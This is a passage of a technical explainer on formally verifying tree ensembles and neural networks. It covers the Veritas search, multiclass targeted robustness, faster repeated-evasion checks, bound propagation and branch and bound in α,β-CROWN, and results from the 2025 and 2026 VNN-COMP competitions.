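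The weight also limits how bad such a solution can be. If its output is $T(x)$, the true maximum is at most $T(x)/\epsilon$, provided that no leaf has a negative value. Without that condition the formula can fail. For example, if the search finds the true maximum of −1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the formula gives an upper limit of −2, which is too low. Adding a constant to all leaves of a tree and subtracting it from the ensemble's total removes negative values without changing the model. Devos and colleagues preferred the upper limits from the unweighted search, which tightened faster and more smoothly.

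Devos and colleagues describe a different rule in their 2024 paper. Veritas considers all states whose unweighted score is within $\epsilon$ of the best and can extend the deepest of them first. The solution it finds is then at most $\epsilon$ below the maximum. States in this version are boxes, and a tree counts as settled once the box can reach only one of its leaves. A box with age < 40 and height < 200 settles the first two toy trees at once.

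### From a maximum to a robustness radius

A single search shows whether the model is robust at one distance. To estimate the radius, Veritas repeats the search at different distances, using the same ten-step halving procedure as Chen's method.

The toy person aged 60, with height 180 and BMI 21, gets a "no" and has a radius of 20. Suppose the procedure starts with the range from 0 to 32:

- For changes smaller than 16, only the leaves worth −13 and −1 are reachable in the first two trees. The first upper limit is −13 − 1 + 7 = −7, so the "no" is robust.
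- For changes smaller than 24, the search finds a configuration worth 9, for instance at age 39. The "no" isn't robust at this distance.
- For changes smaller than 20, the age stays above 40 and the limit is −7 again. The radius is therefore between 20 and 24.

After ten searches the range is 0.03 wide. Every search in this example gives a clear answer. On a large model, a search may run out of time without finding a counterexample while the upper limit is still above zero. Veritas then treats the distance as unproven and tries a smaller one, so the final radius may be too small but never too large.

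### Enforcing constraints during the search

Devos and colleagues have Veritas check each new state and add it to the open list only if some input in its box satisfies the constraints. Extending a state only shrinks its box, so if a state fails this check, all its extensions would fail too. Searching without the constraints and then discarding any solution that breaks them would waste time, because constraints often rule out large parts of the search space.

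For example, if age must be over 60, the toy search rejects [3] immediately and [−13, −14] one step later. The best remaining total is −13 + 5 + 7 = −1. If a constraint only limits individual features to intervals, as a norm ball does, Veritas can delete the unreachable leaves before the search starts.

Other constraints involve several features, such as the rule that exactly one of the yes-or-no columns for a category is "yes". Without that rule, a search could return a football action that is both a pass and a shot. The user has to supply such rules, and complicated ones can be hard to check.

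### Speed and accuracy in the 2021 experiments

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with exact MILP and with Chen's merging method on seven datasets. All models were XGBoost ensembles with the same numbers of trees and depths as in Chen's experiments. The table gives the average time per example and the proven radius as a share of the exact radius that MILP computed.

| Dataset | MILP, time | Merging, time | Merging, share of radius | Veritas, time | Veritas, share of radius |
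|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 37.3 s | 2.88 s | 56.9% | 0.505 s | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 0.253 s | 86.8% | 6.47 s | 90.8% |
| higgs | 2,640 s | 2.87 s | 46.3% | 1.45 s | 88.1% |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s | 90.0% | 0.33 s | 99.5% |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 4.26 s | 83.5% | 2.21 s | 85.5% |
| webspam | 36.2 s | 1.17 s | 68.5% | 1.34 s | 94.7% |
| mnist2v6 | 0.66 s | 0.071 s | 91.7% | 1.6 s | 95.1% |

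The largest gain was on higgs, a particle physics dataset, where Veritas was about 1,800 times faster than MILP. At these speeds, checking 100,000 examples would take MILP more than eight years and Veritas about 40 hours. The higgs averages come from only 100 examples because the exact answers took so long to compute.

Veritas proved a larger average radius than merging on every dataset, but its lead varied. On covtype, a dataset of forest types, merging proved little more than half the exact radius, while Veritas proved nearly all of it. On MNIST, the methods were two percentage points apart. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Veritas took about 25 times as long as merging to gain four percentage points.

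On mnist2v6, where the task is to tell handwritten twos from sixes, MILP found the exact radius in less than half the time Veritas needed for an approximate one, even though the model has 1,000 trees. Devos and colleagues couldn't explain this. The number of trees is evidently a poor guide to how long MILP takes, since Kantchelian's solver had run for a day without finishing on another 1,000-tree model for the same two digits that had been trained to resist attacks.

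Veritas also gives the user more control over the running time than merging does. Merging works in a few large steps, each of which takes far more computation than the last. On ten covtype examples, it took 0.43 seconds on average with two levels of merging and 11 seconds with three, with no setting in between. With four levels, it ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory. Veritas extends one state at a time, so a user can stop it at almost any point, and it never used more than 150 megabytes in these experiments.

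MILP solvers also produce upper and lower limits as they run, but on these problems the limits stayed far apart until just before the solver finished. The MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one when its limits were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact value.

The developers ran these tests and wrote the MILP program themselves, following Kantchelian's equations and using the commercial solver Gurobi. They left out VoTE and Silva because those tools check a fixed distance and don't estimate the radius.

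### Popular videos and shots from the corner

Because Veritas accepts any question that fits the general formula, Devos and colleagues also used it to explore what models had learned. One model, with 100 trees, predicts how many views a YouTube video will get from the words in its title and description. The researchers gave Veritas a few starting words and asked which extra words, up to a set limit, would raise the prediction most. For a video with the words "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost five orders of magnitude.

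The group had used treeck to ask a similar question about a smaller model, but they had to choose a threshold first, so they asked whether a single word could change the predicted views a hundredfold. Veritas searches for the largest change without needing a threshold. The same kind of query could show how much a person's sex or postcode can change an insurance price.

Devos and colleagues also queried a football model that estimates the chance that a shot becomes a goal. They asked for 200 shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted chance. As expected, many were from just outside the area, straight in front of the goal, but others were from near the corner flags, where scoring is very hard.

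The training data contained 11 shots from within five metres of a corner, and eight of them were goals. This is probably because of how people labelled the data. When a player kicks the ball from the corner, annotators usually record a pass or a cross, and they call it a shot only if it leads to a goal or a save. The model learned this labelling habit as if it were a fact about football. An accuracy test would probably miss the error, because test data labelled in the same way would contain it too.

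Other researchers have since built Veritas into larger systems. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, studies policies, which are models that choose an agent's next action. The paper adapts a method for proving the safety of neural policies to tree ensembles by sending the method's queries to Veritas instead of an SMT solver.

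### What the released software supports

Devos and colleagues distribute Veritas as a free Python package. Version 0.2.3 has ready-made builds for Python 3.8 to 3.12 on Linux, macOS and Windows. The project's GitHub page, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles with VERITAS*, lists adversarial examples, robustness checks, dominant features and domain-specific questions as supported uses. Since 2024, Veritas has also handled multiclass models directly.

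Veritas has one function that converts ensembles from the common libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn, so users don't have to rebuild their models. The example on the project's page converts a random forest of three trees whose leaves hold probabilities. Veritas adds −1.5 to the sum of the trees' outputs, so the total is positive exactly when the average probability is above one half. The search then treats the forest like a boosted model.

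### Where the search slows down

In the worst case, Veritas, like merging, must check every combination of leaves. Its advantage comes from skipping states whose scores are too low to matter, which works only if those scores are good estimates. If many trees have leaves with large values that can each be reached, but not by the same input, the scores stay too high and Veritas has to extend many states. The upper and lower limits can then stay far apart until time or memory runs out, though the user can still see from the gap how far off the answer could be.

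Random forests seem to be harder for Veritas than boosted models. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) ran Veritas and MILP on ten datasets to check whether each of up to 10,000 examples per model had a counterexample within a fixed distance, with a limit of one minute per check. On miniboone, a particle physics dataset, Veritas took 3.7 minutes to check all the examples with a boosted model and three hours with a random forest, using the same distance for both. On higgs, it took 1.4 minutes with the boosted model and an hour with the forest.

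MILP had the same difficulty. It took 3.7 hours on the boosted higgs model, and on six of the ten random forests it reached a six-hour limit before trying every example. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also found boosted models faster to verify with MILP. But the models in that comparison differed in depth and number of trees, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the type of ensemble.

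The slowdown can also be sudden. When Cascioli and colleagues gradually added trees to a random forest for MNIST, Veritas's running time jumped between 75 and 100 trees.

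## Verifying models with many classes and large test sets

The toy ensemble answers only "yes" or "no", but Devos and colleagues derived it from a random forest with three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each leaf of that forest holds one count per class, and the forest predicts the class with the highest total:

- Tree 1 gives [5, 2, 4] if age < 40, and [5, 18, 12] otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives [2, 3, 13] if height < 200. Otherwise it gives [3, 17, 3] if age < 50, and [5, 0, 0] if not.
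- Tree 3 gives [8, 1, 1] if BMI < 28. Otherwise it gives [1, 2, 13] if height < 200, and [1, 17, 2] if not.

Subtracting the second count from the first in every leaf gives the toy ensemble. For example, the leaves of tree 1 become 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 − 18 = −13. "Yes" in the earlier examples therefore meant only that class 0 scored higher than class 1.

Most verifiers for tree ensembles expect two classes. They handle more classes by subtracting the score of one class from that of each other class in turn, so a model with ten classes becomes nine two-class problems. For a random forest, each problem uses the original trees with new leaf values. A boosted model has separate trees for every class, so Chen and colleagues combine the trees of both classes and flip the signs of one class's leaf values.

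### Every pair has a solution, but the class never wins

Suppose someone wants to know whether the forest ever predicts class 0. Comparing class 0 with each other class separately is not enough to tell. A person aged 32, with height 175 and BMI 20, gets the scores [15, 6, 18], so class 0 beats class 1, but the forest predicts class 2. With height 201, the same person gets [16, 20, 8], so class 0 beats class 2, but the forest predicts class 1.

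Class 0 beats class 1 only at heights below 200, and it beats class 2 only at heights of 200 or more. No height satisfies both conditions, so the forest never predicts class 0.

Devos and colleagues also give a version of the forest in which three of the counts for class 1 are lower by two. The same two people are still solutions to the pairwise questions, and class 0 still doesn't win for either of them. But a person aged 51, with height 204 and BMI 20, now gets [18, 17, 13], so class 0 can win. A "yes" to every pairwise question therefore doesn't determine whether class 0 can win.

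If class 0 can't beat class 1 anywhere in a region, it can't win there, so a single "no" is enough to rule a class out. The pairwise method is sound for this purpose but incomplete, because a "yes" against every other class doesn't prove that the class can win.

### Any other class, or one particular class

Ordinary robustness fails if any other class can score higher than the original one, so the pairwise method works by checking each rival class separately. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a radius for each rival and take the smallest.

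The 32-year-old who is 175 centimetres tall is in class 2. Neither of the other classes can outscore class 2 until the height reaches 200 centimetres, so both pairwise radii are 25. The smallest radius is therefore 25, which is correct because the prediction changes to class 1 at 200 centimetres.

The targeted question asks whether one *particular* class $t$ can win, and for this the target must beat all its rivals at the same input. The pairwise method allows a different input for each rival. With $f_c(x)$ as the score of class $c$, the first condition below is the one the user needs, and the second is the one the pairwise method checks:

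$$\exists x\ \forall c \neq t:\ f_t(x) > f_c(x) \qquad\qquad \forall c \neq t\ \exists x:\ f_t(x) > f_c(x)$$

Devos and colleagues describe the fault as affecting "robustness checking" generally, but their proof and experiments concern the targeted question. Robustness radii and verified accuracies computed through pairs, including Chen's results for handwritten digits, remain valid.

### Scoring all the classes in one search

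To answer the targeted question, Devos and colleagues changed what Veritas maximises. With class 0 as the target, the new objective is its lead over its strongest rival:

$$\max_x\ \Big[f_0(x) - \max_{c \neq 0} f_c(x)\Big]$$

If the maximum is above zero, the search returns an input where class 0 wins. If it is below zero, class 0 never wins.

The search works as before, except that each state now needs an optimistic estimate for several classes. Veritas adds up the largest reachable leaf values for the target and the smallest reachable ones for each rival. It then subtracts the total of the strongest rival. On the three-class forest, the search takes two steps:

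| Region | Most for class 0 | Least for class 1 | Least for class 2 | Best possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 18 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Age < 40 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Age ≥ 40 | 18 | 19 | 13 | −1 |
| Age < 40, height < 200 | 15 | 6 | 18 | −3 |
| Age < 40, height ≥ 200 | 16 | 20 | 8 | −4 |

The last three regions cover every input, and class 0 scores lower than another class in all of them. As in the two-class search, the highest open score is a valid upper limit at every step.

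Minimising the same lead directly tests ordinary robustness. If the original class's smallest lead within the norm ball is above zero, the model cannot predict any other class there. This takes one search instead of a series of pairwise searches.

For boosted models, the search can compare the sums directly, because the softmax function that turns them into probabilities doesn't change which class is highest. Questions about the probabilities themselves are harder. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* notes that its method extends directly to random forests with many classes, but would need to approximate softmax for boosted models.

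VoTE, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani described in 2019, computes the scores of all classes together for each region. They later used it on a model of an aircraft collision avoidance system with five possible advisories. One requirement was that, in certain situations, the system must advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". VoTE proved this for a boosted model with 200 trees in about ten minutes. Devos and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier approach that could reason about more than two classes at once, although VoTE already did. Their new contribution in 2024 was a search that uses all the classes to decide where to look next.

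### How often the pairwise answers fail

Devos and colleagues tested both methods on seven datasets, using XGBoost boosted models and scikit-learn random forests. In each of four rounds, they took 500 correctly classified test examples and asked, for every other class, whether a small change could make the model predict that class. This gave 136,000 targeted questions for each type of model.

They report that the pairwise method gave "incorrect results" 7% to 30% of the time. These are cases in which every pairwise question had a solution but the model assigned none of the solutions to the target class. "Inconclusive" is a more accurate word, and their own results table uses it. In some of these cases the target class could win at another input, and in others it couldn't win at all. The table separates the two, as percentages of all questions:

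| Dataset | Classes | Boosted: target can win | Boosted: target can't win | Forest: target can win | Forest: target can't win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| img (synthetic) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| wine | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| bean | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| mnist | 10 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| letter | 26 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| pendigits | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| sensorless | 11 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Excluding the synthetic dataset, the range was 7% to 30% for boosted models and 9% to 27% for random forests. The figure for boosted models on the synthetic dataset was 1.8%.

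The number of wrong answers depends on how the user interprets an inconclusive result. A user who assumes the target can win is wrong only in the "can't win" columns, which account for at most 4% of questions for boosted models, except on the letter dataset. A user who assumes the target can't win is wrong in the other columns.

Veritas solved the pairwise problems correctly in all these cases. The error came from translating the user's question into pairs, so fixing bugs in the verifier wouldn't have helped. A verifier can correctly solve a badly posed problem, and its proof won't reveal the mistake.

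The repair makes boosted models slower to check. The new search involves the trees of every class instead of the two in a pairwise problem, which on the letter dataset means 520 trees instead of 40. On the bean dataset, the average time per question rose from less than 0.01 seconds to 0.77. Random forests use the same trees either way, and on letter the new search took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.21 for all the pairs. Devos and colleagues chose models small enough that no search ran out of time, so larger ones could be much slower.

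### Policies that choose between actions

The targeted question is central when each class is an action. Jain and colleagues verify policies by grouping similar situations and repeatedly using Veritas to check whether the policy can choose a given action anywhere in a group. They use the results to map the situations the policy can lead to, then check whether any are unsafe.

Treating inconclusive pairwise results as "no" would be more dangerous than treating them as "yes". A wrong "no" would remove a move that the policy can make, so an unsafe policy might pass as safe, while a wrong "yes" would add a move that never happens, which could cause a false alarm.

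Veritas's multiclass search accepts only constraints that limit single features to intervals, but these policies also need constraints such as $y - x = 3$. Jain and colleagues express these as extra trees. If an input breaks such a constraint, the trees lower the target action's score so far that it can't be the highest.

Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, compute the set of all situations in which each action is chosen, instead of checking one group at a time. On the standard benchmarks, their program was faster than Jain's method and verified more policies.

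### Checking a whole test set

To measure verified accuracy, a verifier has to check every correctly classified test input, and a few seconds per input add up to hours. The checks are independent, so the simplest remedy is to run them in parallel. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did this with VoTE on a test set of handwritten digits, allowing up to 60 seconds per image. For a random forest of 75 trees, using 32 processor cores reduced the total time from 7,860 seconds to 296.

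VoTE left 95 images unresolved in the parallel run and 84 on a single core, possibly because the parallel cores slowed each other down. Unresolved images count as unproven, so they can only make the verified accuracy too low. In both runs, they made up less than 1% of the test set.

Cascioli and colleagues reduce the work by reusing results from earlier checks. Most verifiers start afresh on each input, although counterexamples for different inputs tend to change the same few features. Across 10,000 counterexamples for a model of handwritten digits, fewer than 10% of the pixels changed more than 5% of the time. The same was true of the features in a web spam model.

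The method first runs a few hundred checks and counts how often each feature changes. It then selects the 5% to 40% of features that change most often, using a statistical test to decide how many. It aims for 90% confidence that a search limited to these features will miss a counterexample in at most a quarter of cases. For each later input, the method fixes all the other features at that input's values and deletes the branches that can no longer be reached. Veritas or a MILP solver then searches the smaller ensemble.

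Any counterexample this search finds is genuine, because the deleted branches do not affect the model's output for it. But a search that finds none proves very little. In the two-class toy ensemble, the person aged 60 with height 180 and BMI 21 gets a "no" with a radius of 20. If the search may change only height and BMI, the highest possible sum is −13 + 5 + 7 = −1, so it finds no counterexample at any distance. That result is correct for changes to height and BMI alone, but the search misses the "yes" at age 39.

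### What the faster methods still prove

Cascioli and colleagues tested two versions on ten datasets. The first, which uses only the restricted search, was on average nine times as fast as the full search and found a counterexample in about 90% of the cases where one existed. This version may be enough for generating many counterexamples to retrain a model, but it can't prove robustness.

The second version runs the full search whenever the restricted one finds nothing or runs out of time. It was four times as fast on average and can still prove robustness, because every "robust" verdict comes from the full search. Verified accuracy therefore stays the same, apart from any differences due to time limits. On a random forest trained on road safety data, Veritas took 41 minutes to check 10,000 examples with the full search, 13 minutes with the second version and just over one minute with the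 first.

These averages probably overstate the gain for a robust model. The second version saves time only when the restricted search finds a counterexample, and about 97% of the inputs had one at the distances in these experiments. If most inputs were robust, the full search would run for most of them. On one forest trained for robustness, about a fifth of the inputs had no counterexample. The second version needed the full search for 34% of that forest's inputs, and with MILP it was only 1.6 times as fast.

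Both versions can also distort the average distance to the nearest counterexample, which researchers often report as a measure of robustness. Once the restricted search finds a counterexample, the program doesn't look for a closer one that changes other features. On a boosted model of handwritten digits, MILP gave a true average distance of 0.006, while the second version gave 0.020, overstating the model's robustness by a factor of more than three.

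The tests covered only two-class problems and the L-infinity norm. Cascioli and colleagues also found no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features or only categorical features, which include many ordinary tables.

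## How neural network verifiers work

Neural network verifiers follow much the same plan as Veritas and VoTE. They quickly compute a bound on the output, then refine it wherever it is too loose to show whether the property holds. But a tree verifier only has to compare intervals and add up leaf values, while a network verifier has to follow weighted sums through layers of ReLUs.

### Three ways to bound a small network

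Consider a network with one input $x$, between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

One of the two terms is always zero, so $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and its maximum is 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each neuron. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This limit is sound but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent even though the first reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$. The toy ensemble's limit of 15 was too high for the same reason.

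A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

When the verifier adds these lines, $x$ cancels and the sum is exactly 1. Unlike the intervals, the lines show how each term depends on $x$.

The verifier could also split the input range at zero. If $x$ is at least zero, the second neuron outputs zero and $y = x$. If $x$ is at most zero, the first outputs zero and $y = -x$. Intervals then give a limit of 1 on each half.

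### Bound propagation through many layers

In a larger network, the verifier first needs a range $[l, u]$ for the input $z$ of each hidden neuron. If $l$ is at least zero, the ReLU passes $z$ through unchanged, and if $u$ is at most zero, it outputs zero. Only the unstable neurons, whose input can have either sign, need an approximation:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

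To find an upper limit on the output, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. The result is a weighted sum over the previous layer. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of this sum over the norm ball. With centre $\hat{x}$ and radius $\epsilon$ under the L-infinity norm, the largest value of $a \cdot x + c$ is $a \cdot \hat{x} + \epsilon \sum_i |a_i| + c$.

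The same procedure, applied one layer at a time, supplies the ranges for the hidden neurons.

The range fixes the upper line, but any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, and a good choice can matter a lot. Take another small network, again with $x$ between −1 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

The network's output is zero for negative $x$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to zero at $x = 1$. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. The linear bound uses the second neuron's lower line because that neuron's output weight is negative, so $y \le (x+1)/2 - \alpha(2x-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the line's slope. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a bound of 3, $\alpha = 0$ gives 1, and the best slope, $\alpha = 1/4$, gives 0.75.

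α,β-CROWN, whose main developers are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, looks for good slopes by gradient ascent. It repeatedly adjusts all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the limit. Every slope along the way gives a sound limit, so the program can stop at any time.

### Branch and bound

Suppose the property is that this second network's output never exceeds 0.6. The limit of 0.75 neither proves nor disproves it, but the verifier can prove it by splitting the first neuron into its two cases. For $x \le 0$, the output is zero. For $x \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs exactly $x$, so $y \le x - \alpha(2x-1)$, and a slope of $\alpha = 1/2$ gives a limit of 0.5. The verifier doesn't need to split the second neuron, even though that neuron is still unstable for $x \ge 0$.

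This method is branch and bound, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the backbone of several advanced tools. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute a limit on the output for the current subproblem. If the limit proves the property, drop the subproblem.
2. If an input breaks the property, stop and return it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two, either by fixing the sign of one unstable neuron's input or by cutting the range of one network input, and repeat.

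The number of subproblems can grow exponentially, so much effort goes into tightening bounds after each split and choosing which neuron to split next. Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons also depends on the network. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues.

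### How α,β-CROWN uses the splits

Splitting a neuron usually leaves a region that isn't a box. For example, if two inputs each range from −1 to 1, a neuron whose input is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is active where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, which is a triangle in one corner of the square of possible inputs. If the verifier has to minimize $x_1 + 2x_2$ over that triangle, the correct answer is 1, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, but minimizing over the whole square gives −3.

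Ordinary bound propagation can't carry such a constraint through the network, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, so a split may bring little benefit. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the remedy, which is to add a multiple of the constraint to the expression. In the triangle, $1 - x_1 - x_2$ is never positive, so adding $\beta$ times this quantity, with $\beta \ge 0$, can only lower the expression. The minimum over the whole square is then a valid lower limit for the triangle:

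$$\min_{x \in [-1,1]^2} \big[x_1 + 2x_2 + \beta(1 - x_1 - x_2)\big] = \beta - |1-\beta| - |2-\beta|$$

Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 2 raises the limit from −3 to 1, the exact answer. α,β-CROWN optimises these multipliers together with the slopes.

These methods run well on graphics processors (GPUs) because bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The subproblems are also independent, so the verifier can process many of them at once.

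### What Clip-and-Verify added

The upper line for a neuron depends on its range $[l, u]$. For a range from −1 to 1, the line is 0.5 too high at zero, and for a range from −0.2 to 1 it is only 0.17 too high. Each split narrows the possible inputs, which could narrow the ranges of all the hidden neurons. But there are usually far more hidden neurons than outputs, so verifiers computed these ranges once at the start and reused them in every subproblem.

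*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to update the ranges with less computation, using linear constraints that the search already produces. Some of these constraints come from splits, and others come from the bound on the output. The output bound can show that part of the region already satisfies the property, so the verifier only has to examine the rest.

"Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box. In the triangle above, neither input can exceed 1 and their sum is at least 1, so both must be at least 0. The square shrinks to a quarter of its area, and the lower limit on $x_1 + 2x_2$ rises from −3 to 0. The verifier then applies every neuron's stored linear bounds to the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

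"Complete clipping" uses the constraint itself and finds the best multiplier for each neuron. The limit is a piecewise linear function of $\beta$, whose segments meet at 1 and 2 in the example. The program sorts these meeting points and finds the one where the limit stops rising, which gives the exact value of 1. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy, even when stopped after ten iterations.

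Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

### SMT and MILP solvers

An earlier line of work gave the whole problem to a solver. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex in 2017 as an SMT solver for ReLU networks, and others encoded networks as mixed-integer linear programs. The MILP encoding of an unstable ReLU with output $v$ needs one zero-or-one variable $p$, which is 1 when the neuron is active:

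$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le u\,p, \qquad v \le z - l(1-p)$$

Setting $p = 1$ forces $v = z$, and setting $p = 0$ forces $v = 0$. If $p$ can be fractional, the last two constraints together give exactly the upper line used in bound propagation. Bound propagation is therefore a fast but less precise alternative to solving the relaxed MILP.

Newer tools still use both older techniques. α,β-CROWN can pass smaller networks to a MILP solver after using its own bounds to narrow the neurons' ranges. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises its search like an SMT solver and learns from combinations of neuron states that it has already ruled out.

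### How this differs from verifying trees

VoTE can split a region until the output is constant on each piece. In a network, the output still varies within a region even after every neuron's state is fixed, and the region's sides can lie at any angle to the axes. Each unstable neuron can double the number of these regions.

Linear approximations seem to work much better for networks than for trees, where Chen and colleagues found the relaxed MILP's bounds too loose to be much use. This is probably because a line fits a ReLU fairly closely but fits the sudden jumps in a tree's output badly.

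### The 2025 competition

The best public evidence on how well these methods work comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each test case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

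The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it and the others score in proportion, so large and small benchmarks count equally. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the participants voted to include it, and into the extended track otherwise. In 2025 there were 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, and the organisers ranked seven tools.

The table gives regular-track scores for these tools in 2025 and 2026, together with Vibecheck, which came second in 2026.

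| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |

In many test cases nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. In 2025 they found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two rankings, one strict and one that allowed an error of up to 0.000001.

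The choice of ranking made a large difference on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV received no penalty in the strict ranking and won the benchmark, but in the other ranking 19 of its proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV's entry included a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

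SobolBox had a similar problem on safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 questions about classifying sentences. It reported 795 properties as true, but α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the 1,080 and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox samples the network's outputs instead of bounding them, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. Across the regular track, SobolBox had 55 wrong answers in the strict ranking and 437 in the other ranking.

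### The 2026 competition

For the 2026 competition, the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to prove another tool wrong.

Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks, with six more in the extended track. α,β-CROWN won both tracks and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular cases. Vibecheck solved 3,108, with no wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

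The next table gives the share of cases α,β-CROWN solved on some of the benchmarks. A case counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
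| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| ViT (photographs, transformer networks) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | 100% |

Verifying small networks with few inputs is largely a solved problem, but size alone doesn't predict difficulty well. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases are easier than its size suggests because they allow only one pixel to change. The transformers in the table are small and can still be hard to verify, because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

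These percentages also depend on which cases the benchmarks include. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a basic bound propagation method could already verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University obtained a more representative figure by running α,β-CROWN on the full test sets of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, about 5% of the checks (2,994 of 60,000) timed out, though the rate for one network was 14%.

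Kaulen also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries optimised linear bounds without splitting. In the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. α,β-CROWN's advantage was therefore mostly in proving properties, where splitting and tighter bounds help.

Wrong answers were still common among the weaker tools. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on safeNLP, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

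The competition can also miss a false proof, because a "proved" answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT came tenth overall and had ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its ViT results may be correct, but a false proof would be unlikely to be detected, because the benchmark's creators had already removed nearly all the images for which a strong attack could find a counterexample. As a possible remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest the longer-term goal of requiring each tool to output a proof for its "proved" answers.

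## How the two kinds of verifier compare in practice

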